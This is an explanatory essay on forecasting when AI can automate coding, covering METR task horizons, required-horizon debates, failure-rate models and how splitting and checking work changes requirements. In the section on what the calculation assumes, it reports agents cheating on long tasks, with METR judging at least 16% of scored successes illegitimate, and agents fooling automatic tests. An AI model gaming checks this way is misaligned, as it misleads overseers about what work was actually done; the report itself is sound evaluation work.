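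To estimate how long the step to larger codebases would take, Lifland treated it as equivalent to four times as much code. On METR's tasks, the amount of code had grown roughly in proportion to the horizon, so this was worth two doublings, or six months at three months each. Lifland then halved the estimate to three months because this step makes tasks harder only by increasing the amount of code. FutureSearch thought this was too optimistic. An AI might have to understand a million lines to make the right change, and finding a bug in a large program might be harder than writing a new program. If developers had to generate artificial training data of this complexity, that could also be a huge challenge.

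Lifland was torn about how much difference missing feedback would make. An AI that could do long projects with tests would already have many of the skills needed to do them without tests. But AI had repeatedly improved faster on checkable benchmarks than he expected, while affecting real work less than he expected. His range for the gap between working with and without feedback runs from less than a month to almost four years.

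Lifland gave this method considerably more weight than the simple extrapolation, because he thought it was useful to model the gaps explicitly instead of raising the required horizon to allow for them. Excluding those for horizon, cost and speed, Lifland's gaps add up to about 18 months. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, that's almost four doublings, which would raise a one-month threshold to about 15 months. FutureSearch's gaps add up to 48 months, or almost 11 doublings, which would raise the same threshold to more than 140 years. The two estimates differ by only two and a half years of progress, so a threshold of many years can come from ordinary estimates of delay.

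Raising the threshold also assumes that the missing skills improve along with the benchmark horizon. But an AI could keep getting better at long projects with clear tests while making little progress on vague ones. A forecaster using a single threshold would not notice this uneven progress until the AI passed the threshold. With separate gaps, each milestone could have its own test, although no suitable benchmarks existed when Lifland and Jurkovic wrote the forecast.

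The method's weakness is that most of the gap sizes are guesses. The forecasters had some data on horizons and costs, but much less on the other gaps. Using this method, Lifland got a median date of 2028, Jurkovic 2027 and FutureSearch 2032.

### A requirement of 125 years

In December 2025, AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which went back to a single required horizon. Its milestone is the automated coder, an AI that, working alone, is as productive as a company's human coders would be without AI. This is a little weaker than replacing the entire coding staff, and people could still be better at some tasks if the AI made up for it elsewhere.

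The model uses the required horizon only to estimate how much "effective compute" an automated coder needs, as the developers explained in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum version of the announcement. Effective compute is the amount of computing power it would take to train an equally capable model using present-day methods. The developers estimate how horizons grow with effective compute, then extend this trend to find the effective compute that corresponds to the required horizon.

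Lifland's median for the required 80% horizon was 125 years, while Daniel Kokotajlo's was three years. AI Futures Project confirmed Lifland's figure, which the model's website showed as 130 because of a rounding error.

Lifland's figure was more than 12 times the ten years he had given in April. The automated coder has a weaker efficiency requirement than the superhuman coder, so greater demands on speed and cost don't explain the increase. The difference between benchmark tasks and real work presumably still accounts for much of the figure. One commenter thought a very long horizon could be reasonable to allow for tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and never write down.

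The figure is also less strange as a team's total output, since 250 engineers do 125 years of work in six months. But they divide up the work, and probably none of them has a task that would take one person a century.

Such a high requirement might also add little delay if horizon growth accelerates. In the AI 2027 forecast, Lifland said he would have liked to give even more weight to very long horizons, but that growth would probably be accelerating strongly anyway by the time horizons reached years.

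### Can a horizon become infinite?

AI Futures Project expects horizon growth to accelerate because it thinks AI will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length. Kokotajlo interprets a horizon of X to mean that you would be better off hiring a person for coding tasks much longer than X and using the AI for much shorter ones. If the AI is better at every length, there is no such X, and the horizon is infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings must get faster at some point, or the horizon must jump.

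Kokotajlo's toy model of this, which came up in the comments under AI Futures Project's announcement, uses two straight lines. A person's performance on a task starts at H and improves by h with each hour of work. An AI's performance starts at A and improves by a. The AI starts higher because it knows more, but it gains less from extra time. The two lines cross at:

t = (A − H) / (h − a)

The AI does better than the person when both have less time than t, and worse when both have more. Suppose the AI starts 10 points ahead and the person gains 1 point per hour. If the AI gains 0.5 points per hour, the person catches up after 20 hours. At 0.9 points per hour, catching up takes 100 hours, and at 0.99 it takes 1,000. Once the AI gains a full point per hour, the person never catches up. So if the AI's ability to use time improves steadily, its horizon grows faster and faster.

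A footnote in the AI 2027 forecast had already given a reason to doubt that this applies to METR's measure. METR scores an AI on how often it succeeds, regardless of whether a person would do better. The 50% horizon is finite as long as success becomes less likely on longer tasks, which is the case in METR's formula whenever β is greater than zero.

People, too, succeed less often on longer tasks, so an AI that exactly matched METR's baseliners at every length would have a horizon of about 90 minutes on METR's scale. By Kokotajlo's definition, no task would be too long for it, because you would never be better off hiring one of the baseliners. According to the footnote, METR's horizons might still become extremely long, which would give some support to accelerating growth, but it was unclear how much this implied about growth in the range that matters for the forecast.

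A reader with a background in physics raised a different objection in comments that AI Futures Project answered, arguing that a superhuman AI only needs a longer horizon than one person could achieve in a lifetime. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of it, so an AI that was 80% reliable at ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. The reader thought even one month might be enough for a superhuman coder. Horizons could keep doubling long after that without ever becoming infinite, as chess programs have kept improving since they overtook people. The reader also doubted the straight lines, since performance usually levels off as people or AI systems get more time.

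Kokotajlo agreed that the real curves flatten, but said the toy model gave the same qualitative result with curved lines. He also accepted that it was reasonable to assume constant doublings together with a lower requirement for the automated coder.

A required horizon therefore only makes sense together with an assumption about how fast horizons will grow. A forecaster who expects growth to accelerate sharply can require a horizon of 125 years without predicting a date far in the future. Combining that requirement with another forecaster's assumption of a constant doubling time gives a much later date, which neither of them may believe.

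METR thinks the argument for infinite horizons is good, but notes that there is little data on how quickly growth would accelerate. It says that changing the model's single parameter for acceleration can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, which is partly why it built a simpler forecasting model without horizons. Kokotajlo found a smaller effect with his own estimates. Assuming a constant doubling time delayed his date by five years, to 2034, but only to 2030 with the faster recent pace of about four months per doubling.

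### Objections and revisions in 2026

When the model came out, Kokotajlo himself was unsure how long a horizon would be required, and asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years.

A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, who was collecting data on how horizons relate to faster research, called both 3 years and 125 years "complete overkill". One of the forecasters, evidently Kokotajlo, agreed about 125 years and said this was a large part of why his own figure was lower.

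The commenter had in mind automating enough coding that experiments and research taste would become the main limits on progress. That could happen while a company still needed some programmers, so it should require a shorter horizon than an automated coder would. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggested that AI research might start to speed up substantially at a one-month horizon. Replacing all the coders could still require a much longer one.

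Another reader argued that the requirement was too high because METR had tested most models with only basic software around them. An AI with better tools could divide up a project, check the parts and save its progress. It might be able to build those tools with a much shorter horizon than it would need to do the whole project without them. AI Futures Project replied that METR had since tried other setups, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, but agreed that it would be reasonable to lower the requirement a little. The reader wasn't sure of the argument, since designing good tools for an unfamiliar project might also take a long horizon.

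A few months later, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The update mentions no change to Lifland's figure. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, but the lower requirement probably explains less than half of this shift. Going from three years to one saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new estimate of four months per doubling. He had also raised his estimate of how fast horizons were growing.

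In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project made horizons only one of three ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, saying it was unclear what horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. It now gives the most weight to a second method, based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI company.

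The threshold for coding uplift is less uncertain. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was about 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. Using the full model's suggested threshold of 32 adds only four months. By comparison, Kokotajlo's one-year horizon and Lifland's 125-year horizon are seven doublings apart.

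But uplift is harder to measure than a horizon. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 something like a lower bound on current uplift, and a forecast starting from that value would need almost nine doublings instead of four. Using uplift removes much of the uncertainty about the threshold but adds uncertainty about where AI is now.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. They acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased their choice of parameters, although they had tried not to look at the results.

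Kokotajlo raised a practical problem with long thresholds in December 2025. The cost of building tasks and paying people to attempt them grows exponentially as the tasks get longer. He worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, which would make it hard to tell whether they were accelerating or still doubling at a steady pace. Nobody could time a person on a 125-year task, so a forecaster who requires that horizon relies on extrapolation that measurements can't confirm.

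### How far away the thresholds are

Because horizons grow by doubling, these thresholds are closer together in time than they look. The table starts from 40 hours, about the best 50% horizon that METR reported in November 2026. The third column uses a constant 3.6 months per doubling, the pace that Faisal reports. The last column starts at the same pace, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the accelerating simulations of the AI 2027 forecast.

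| Required horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Months at a constant pace | Months if doublings get shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 1,000 hours (Lifland's 2025 figure for real work) | 4.6 | 17 | 14 |
| One work year (Kokotajlo, 2026) | 5.6 | 20 | 16 |
| Ten work years (Lifland, 2025) | 9 | 32 | 22 |
| 125 work years (Lifland, December 2025) | 12.6 | 45 | 26 |
| Infinite | no finite number | never | 36 |

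If the horizon doubles at a constant pace, requiring ten years rather than one month moves the forecast date back by about two years, and requiring 125 years adds another 13 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon grows from ten years to 125 in about four months and becomes infinite ten months after that.

Lifland and Kokotajlo set their thresholds at 80% success, but the 40-hour starting point is a 50% horizon. The corresponding 80% horizon is roughly 7 to 10 hours, and starting from there adds seven to nine months to the time needed to reach each threshold at the constant pace.

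## How success rates, splitting and checking change the required horizon

For an AI to finish a project more than half the time, its 50% horizon must be longer than the project. The horizon can be much shorter if the AI works in short pieces that are each checked. Simple probability gives rough estimates of both effects, under assumptions that real projects may not meet.

### A constant chance of failure

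The simplest way to convert between success rates comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting minutes of human working time as usual. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success.

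You would expect this pattern if tasks were chains of steps, longer tasks had more steps, and one failed step ruined the whole task. Ord took the good fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that something like this happens, and that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

To find the horizon at another success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

t = T × log₂(1/p)

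For an 80% success rate, log₂(1.25) is about 0.32, so the 80% horizon is 0.32T. The same calculation gives 0.15T at 90% and 0.014T at 99%. If an agent's 50% horizon is 16 hours, its horizon is about 5 hours at 80%, 2.4 hours at 90% and 14 minutes at 99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% divides the horizon by another ten.

METR's measured 80% horizons are somewhat shorter than this, at roughly a quarter to a fifth of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered that ratio, about 0.25, close enough to 0.32 given how noisy the measurements were. For models released between November 2025 and April 2026, the 80% horizon was a quarter to a tenth of the 50% horizon, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap, with horizons of 12 hours at 50% and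 70 minutes at 80%.

Some of that gap may come from the curve METR fits, which treats failure on a very easy task as almost impossible. A few odd failures on short tasks therefore flatten the whole curve. METR (2026) tested this in a March note by counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. METR also warned in a January note that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's measured 80% horizon.

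Researchers also disagree about what an 80% horizon should mean when some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects this because they fit it to all the tasks at each length. Moss conceded misdescribing METR's method but doubted that the curve captured the variation properly. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best AI models, so the two reanalyses differ by a factor of about 20.

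### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's assumption by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how the risk of failure changes over time. It adds one parameter, k, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord assumed. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI system, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For METR's human baseliners, k was about 0.37.

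This persuaded Ord, who dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). If the rate falls during a task, agents do better than the constant-rate formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

The threshold for a reliable AI depends heavily on which curve is right. The table gives the 50% horizon an agent would need to complete a 160-hour project, about one work month, in a single attempt. METR's curve uses the same slope as the invented agent in the first section (β = 0.6), and the Weibull curve uses k = 0.6, which Ord considers typical of AI agents.

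| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 hours | 160 hours | 160 hours |
| 80% | 500 hours | 790 hours | 1,060 hours |
| 90% | 1,050 hours | 2,030 hours | 3,700 hours |
| 99% | 5.5 work years | 16 work years | 93 work years |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve give horizons that differ by about a factor of two at an 80% success rate and a factor of 17 at 99%. The data aren't enough to tell which curve is right, because the two are nearly identical in the range where METR has most of its measurements. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve did better for seven AI models and METR's curve did better for seven others. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR doesn't report them because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

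The failure rate may only appear to fall as an agent works longer. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is high for some tasks and low for others. An agent fails most of the long tasks with high rates, so its successes on long tasks come mainly from those with low rates. The overall success rate then declines more slowly with task length than Ord's formula predicts, even if the agent never becomes more reliable during a task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

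Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of METR's type can't rule this out if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it usually is. The same curve could even come from failure rates that rise during each task. Fitting the curve more precisely wouldn't help, because each point on it comes from different tasks.

In METR's data, an agent's repeated runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time, whereas Fithian would have expected about 60% if every run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. So tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for an agent. Zhao used the repeated runs to separate these differences from changes in the failure rate during a task, and found no sign that the rate falls. For some of the best models, it seemed to rise. But in the newer of METR's two data releases, the rise disappeared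 when Zhao used only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

Zhao's method also assumes that the beginning of a long task is no harder than a short task, but this was false in a simple experiment. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. Some had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains.

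This means an agent might do badly on METR's longer tasks because they are harder from the start, not because its errors build up. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a rising failure rate in other tests of agents, and advises companies to plan for shorter tasks than a constant rate would suggest. Because the evidence points in both directions, Ord's original formula is still a reasonable middle case for working out the effects of splitting up a project.

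### What counts as one task

METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour math problems as one long task, because they are easy to divide up. Nor does it count searching for a few facts in ten million words, since many people or many copies of an AI could each search a part.

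By this rule, a project that splits cleanly requires a horizon only as long as its separate pieces, however long the whole project takes. If a research team spends a work month running 40 separate experiments, and each takes half a day to set up and analyze, the work requires a horizon of about half a day. A forecaster who requires a one-month horizon because research projects last a month is assuming that the work can't be split. The commenter who proposed an "irreducible time horizon" made much the same point.

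However, the parts of a project usually depend on one another more than math problems do. An agent that solves 96% of one-hour math problems will get about 960 out of 1,000 right, which is probably good enough. If a program were split into 1,000 one-hour parts, and a mistake in any part broke it, an agent with the same success rate on each part would almost certainly produce a program that didn't work.

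### Splitting without checking

Under Ord's formula, splitting a project has no effect on the chance that all of it is right. Say the project has length L and someone divides it into n pieces of lengths t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ. If the project succeeds only when every piece does, and the pieces fail independently, its chance of success is the product

2^(−t₁/T) × 2^(−t₂/T) × … × 2^(−tₙ/T) = 2^(−(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)/T) = 2^(−L/T)

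which is exactly the chance of success for the undivided project. Shorter pieces are more reliable, but there are more of them, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours attempts a 160-hour project. The project is ten half-lives long, so the agent's chance of completing it in one go is 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. If the project is split into forty four-hour pieces, the agent's chance of completing each piece is 2^(−4/16), or about 84%. But it has to complete all forty, so its chance of finishing the project is 0.84^40, which is still about 0.1%.

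If the failure rate really fell during a task, splitting the task would lower the chance of success, because each piece would start again at the risky beginning and end before the safer later hours. On METR's curve, the agent has a 12% chance of finishing the whole 160 hours and a 77% chance of finishing each four-hour piece. Forty independent pieces would all succeed only about 0.003% of the time. But if the curve only reflects differences between tasks, this comparison is misleading, because the pieces of an easy project are probably easy too.

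But splitting alone can help if long tasks make their own early steps harder, as in Zhao's experiment. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct answer to step 24, and its failure rate dropped to about that of an ordinary 24-step task. This only works if someone knows the answer to step 24 is correct.

### Splitting with checks

The large gain comes from checking each piece and redoing the bad ones before anything else depends on them. An agent that makes a mistake in hour 150 of an undivided project may have to start over. If someone has checked and saved the first 148 hours, the agent only has to redo the current piece.

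Suppose that, in the same example, the checks catch 90% of bad pieces and never reject a good one. Of 100 attempts at four-hour pieces, about 84 are good and 16 are bad. The checks let 1.6 of the bad ones through, so 98.14% of accepted pieces are good. The probability that all forty pieces are good is 0.9814^40, or about 47%.

If checks catch 99% of bad pieces, only 0.16 bad pieces get through per 100 attempts. This means 99.81% of accepted pieces are good, and the whole project succeeds about 93% of the time. Either way, the agent needs about 47 attempts to get forty accepted pieces. Checking raises the project's chance of success from 0.1% to 47% or 93%, depending on how many bad pieces the checks catch, without any improvement in the agent.

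When the pieces are very short, catching 90% of failures leaves a tenth of the original failure rate, which is equivalent to multiplying the horizon by ten. Catching 99% is equivalent to multiplying it by 100. With 90% caught, the agent with a 16-hour horizon would do as well on the project as an unchecked agent with a 160-hour horizon, and succeed 50% of the time. With 99% caught, it would match an unchecked agent with a 1,600-hour horizon, and succeed 93% of the time. Four-hour pieces already give close to these success rates, so making them shorter would add little reliability.

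The calculation also works in reverse, to find the horizon an agent needs for an 80% chance of finishing the project in four-hour pieces:

| Share of bad pieces the checks catch | 50% horizon needed | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 497 hours | 40 |
| 90% | 51 hours | 42 |
| 99% | 6 hours | 62 |

Checks that catch 90% of errors shorten the required horizon by more than three doublings compared with no checks. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach the requirement about a year sooner. Catching 99% of errors would bring that date forward by about another eleven months. Two forecasters who agree about the agent and the project could therefore disagree about the required horizon by a factor of 80 if one expects no checks and the other expects checks that catch 99% of errors.

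These results don't depend much on Ord's formula. With METR's curve, the agent with a 16-hour horizon completes 77% of four-hour pieces, compared with 84% under Ord's formula. Its chance of finishing the project is then about 31% if checks catch 90% of failed pieces and 89% if they catch 99%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, proved a more general version. They considered a project of N pieces, with up to R attempts at each. If ρ is the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α is the highest chance that an accepted piece is wrong, the project succeeds with a probability of at least

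[(1 − ρ^R) × (1 − α)]^N

Allowing more attempts lowers ρ^R, so the agent is less likely to run out of tries, but it doesn't change α. With unlimited attempts, the agent will eventually produce something that passes the check, but it may still be wrong. For an 80% chance of success on forty pieces, α has to be below about 0.56%. In the example, α is 1.86% with checks that catch 90% of errors and 0.19% with checks that catch 99%.

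Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took splitting much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves the disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 moves, or just over a million. An AI that made one mistake per thousand moves would have essentially no chance of making them all correctly.

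MAKER used a separate call to a language model for each move. In place of a check, it asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with a probability of

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99%, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of completing the million moves without an error. A lead of four would give about 99%, because the extra vote divides each step's error rate by 99. MAKER completed the whole puzzle without an error using relatively small models.

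The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every step is tiny and correct answers to the same step are identical, so the system can count votes by matching them. Two correct programs that each took four hours to write would hardly ever match. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another AI could judge whether differently worded answers are equivalent, but the vote would then depend on that AI's accuracy.

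### How much human time is left

In the 160-hour example, someone still has to write instructions for the pieces and check the results. At 15 minutes each, writing instructions for the forty pieces would take 10 hours and checking the 47 attempts would take almost 12. The project would then take about 22 hours of human work instead of 160, roughly a sevenfold reduction.

A sevenfold saving is well short of full automation, because the project still needs a skilled person for more than half a week. It is also a best case, because with 90% checks, more than half of the projects still contain a mistake at the end. If people had to redo those from scratch, each successful project would take an average of about 46 hours of their time, and the saving would fall to a factor of three and a half. With 99% checks, the average would be only about 24 hours.

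The saving depends mostly on how long checking takes. A fifteen-minute check takes a sixteenth of the four hours a person would need to do a piece. If each check took a tenth as long as the piece, which is METR's minimum for careful code review in some areas, the project would take about 29 hours of human work. If each check took half as long as the piece, the project would take more than 100 hours.

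Very short pieces require more human work for little gain in reliability. Dividing the project into 160 one-hour pieces would raise the chance of success with 90% checks only from 47% to 49%. If each specification and each check took 15 minutes, human work would rise to about 82 hours, about half of what the project would have taken without AI.

A longer horizon is therefore still useful when a project splits easily. An agent with a horizon of 160 hours could do the same project in four pieces of 40 hours, each with the same 84% chance of success. The person would write four sets of instructions instead of 40, and check about five attempts instead of 47. Each check would presumably take much longer than 15 minutes, so human work would fall by less than a factor of ten.

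All these times are invented, and good real figures are hard to find. METR says that working out a speed-up from a horizon would require much richer data on how people spend their time when using AI, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools. Another AI could also write the instructions and check the work. That might remove most of the human work, but the project's success would then depend on how often the checking AI missed a mistake.

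### What the calculation takes for granted

The example assumes that errors are independent, that checks are accurate and take little effort, that someone knows how to divide the project before it starts, and that joining the finished pieces takes no effort. Any of these assumptions may fail in real research, and some failures undermine the result more than others.

Retrying helps only if the agent has a fair chance of success on the next attempt. An agent that completes 84% of four-hour pieces might have an 84% chance on each one, as the example assumes, or it might always succeed on 34 of the forty and always fail on the other six. In METR's results, GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, which suggests that the second case is at least partly true. Fithian's figure of 83% also suggests this.

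In that case, people have to do the six pieces themselves. If the checks are perfect and a person takes over after three failed attempts, that person spends 10 hours on specifications, 13 on checks and 24 on the six pieces. The total is 47 hours, less than a third of 160. Splitting would save a lot of work even if retries were useless, but the agent could never finish the project alone.

Checks may be much less accurate than 90% or 99%. According to Metavert, METR reviewed its agents' results on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, typically because the agent had cheated. If 16% of accepted pieces were bad in the example, the chance that all forty were good would be 0.84^40, or about 0.1%, the same as without any checks. Four-hour pieces might have a lower rate of cheating, and human reviewers did catch these cases. But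 the reviewers' time has to be counted too, and an automatic test that an agent can fool is not a 99% check. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got a horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

The checker may also make the same mistakes as the agent. If the same model writes the code and the tests, it could misunderstand the instructions in both. Another attempt would then be likely to repeat the errors that get through. Meyerson and colleagues had a milder version of this problem even with single moves in a puzzle. Their system discarded answers with a suspicious form, such as bad formatting, partly because those answers were more likely to contain errors that other attempts would share.

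They also took the division into steps as given, and described how to find a good division automatically as an open question. For the Towers of Hanoi, the division follows from the rules of the game. In a project like METR's debugging example, nobody could write the instructions for the fortieth step on the first day, because they depend on what is learned in the first 39. A person or AI who understands the whole project has to keep revising the plan, and that may be the long task that splitting was supposed to remove.

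Finally, forty correct pieces may not work together. Liu and colleagues point out that a correct intermediate answer can leave out assumptions that the next step needs. Two pieces of code might each pass their tests but use different formats for the same file. If joining the pieces were a 16-hour task that nobody could split or check along the way, the agent would get it right half the time, and the 93% chance of success would drop to about 46%. To join them successfully 80% of the time, the agent would need a horizon of about 50 hours, even though 6 hours was enough for the pieces.

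## Which parts of a research project can be divided

Splitting up a research project lowers the required horizon only to the extent that someone can do each piece without knowing the rest. Ngo thought that long projects can almost always be divided this way. Fermat's Last Theorem took far longer than a year to prove, but Ngo expected that people could split even a project like that into subtasks that don't require a full view of the whole, though such a view often helps. Similarly, a PhD thesis takes years but consists of pieces that each take weeks or a few months, so an AI that could do multi-week tasks might complete a thesis with a little oversight.

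The lidar designer who commented on Ngo's post gave a reason for doubt. After a month or two on the new sensor, the designer could respond to a suggestion to lower the laser's peak power by immediately listing the effects on performance and ways to fix the bad ones, even if nobody had raised the question before. The answer took seconds but relied on what the designer had learned over the previous weeks. Newcomers who were each given one short question from the project would have lacked the knowledge to answer it.

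Ngo replied that a month of original lidar research is a one-month task, so the t-AGI scale already counts the learning. Ngo thought it would be unfair to test an AI on the questions that one expert had spent months studying. Both of them could accept this and still disagree about whether the project can be split, since on this view it takes a month because its short questions can't be separated from the learning.

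The important question is whether the designer could have written the understanding down for someone else to use. The commenter doubted that this would work for language models, because training gives a model abilities that it can't get from a prompt. For example, no prompt would make GPT-2 as capable as GPT-3.

### The cost of starting without context

METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers gives a rough price for missing context. Kwa and colleagues report times from both groups for only four issues, all in one code repository:

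| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 13.8 | 64 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 | 76 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 88 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes |

These are the figures behind the finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The ratio varies by more than a factor of three, but the extra time is similar in all four cases. This would happen if the contractors spent a little over an hour learning the code on each issue and then worked about as fast as the maintainers, but four issues are too few to establish that. The contractor's fix for the 20-minute issue also needed changes before METR could use it, so the true extra time for that issue was probably longer.

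If a newcomer needs 80 minutes to learn the context of a task, whatever its length, they take 17 times as long as an insider on a five-minute task, but only a third longer on a four-hour task and 3% longer on a 40-hour task. Longer tasks usually have more context to learn, but someone who stays with a long task learns it only once and can use it until the end.

Dividing a project among separate workers has the opposite effect, because each of them has to do the learning again. The next table shows this for a project that would take an insider 160 hours, with 80 minutes of learning per piece.

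| Number of pieces | Insider's time per piece | Newcomer's time per piece | Newcomers' total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 hours | 161 hours | 161 hours |
| 40 | 4 hours | 5 hours 20 minutes | 213 hours |
| 160 | 1 hour | 2 hours 20 minutes | 373 hours |
| 640 | 15 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes | 1,013 hours |

METR measures task length by the time a newcomer takes, so the third column is the one to compare with a task horizon. Dividing the project into 15-minute pieces instead of four-hour pieces makes each piece 16 times shorter for an insider, but only 3.4 times shorter for a newcomer. However finely the project is divided, each piece takes a newcomer at least as long as it takes to learn the context.

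For METR's repository, this minimum is about 80 minutes, far below the horizons of current models. But if every piece of a project depended on a month or two of learning, as the lidar questions did, the minimum would be 160 to 330 hours, and splitting the project would hardly lower the required horizon.

Working in an unfamiliar codebase may affect an AI quite differently from a contractor. According to Kwa and colleagues, the contractors often didn't know, or had forgotten, the tools and techniques that the code used. The models that the researchers tested in 2025 knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase.

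Samuel Albanie, commenting on METR's results, attributed the contractors' slowness to the time needed for onboarding, which the maintainers had already spread over many earlier tasks. Albanie expected horizons to rise sharply once companies gave agents the records that their staff learn from, and thought an AI could become better informed than any employee, knowing a hundred relevant repositories and ten thousand emails closely. Those records still wouldn't give an agent understanding that nobody has written down, like the lidar designer's.

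### People working in short turns

Ought, a research nonprofit, tested an extreme way of dividing work among people as part of its research on "factored cognition", the idea that a group can solve a complex problem by dividing it into subtasks that each make sense on their own. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes an experiment from late 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a document of notes to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

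The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, which would often have been enough for one person to solve a puzzle alone. But the time was unevenly spread, and 15 of the puzzles never got more than five players. Ought also didn't run a careful comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that the relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

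On one puzzle, 41 people worked in turn for ten minutes each, almost seven hours in total, on a program with a mistake in a single line. They made a lot of progress, but nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find the mistake.

One participant later described opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read them. This player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific job that didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug often couldn't be separated this way because it required understanding both the puzzle and the code. Some players used their turns to tidy the notes for the people after them.

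A later experiment shows how much better splitting works when someone has prepared the pieces. Aghayi and LaToza, in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, had 28 developers build part of an online shop in four-hour sessions. Half worked alone with ordinary tools. The others worked in teams of seven on "microtasks" of the kind that take less than 15 minutes, such as adding one behavior to one function. Each microtask came with everything a developer needed to know about the function.

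A team of seven got 5.76 times as much done as one developer working alone. Individual developers were less productive in the teams by a factor of 1.3, but made their first contribution after 44 minutes instead of 164. Reviewers who didn't know which code came from which group found no significant difference in quality.

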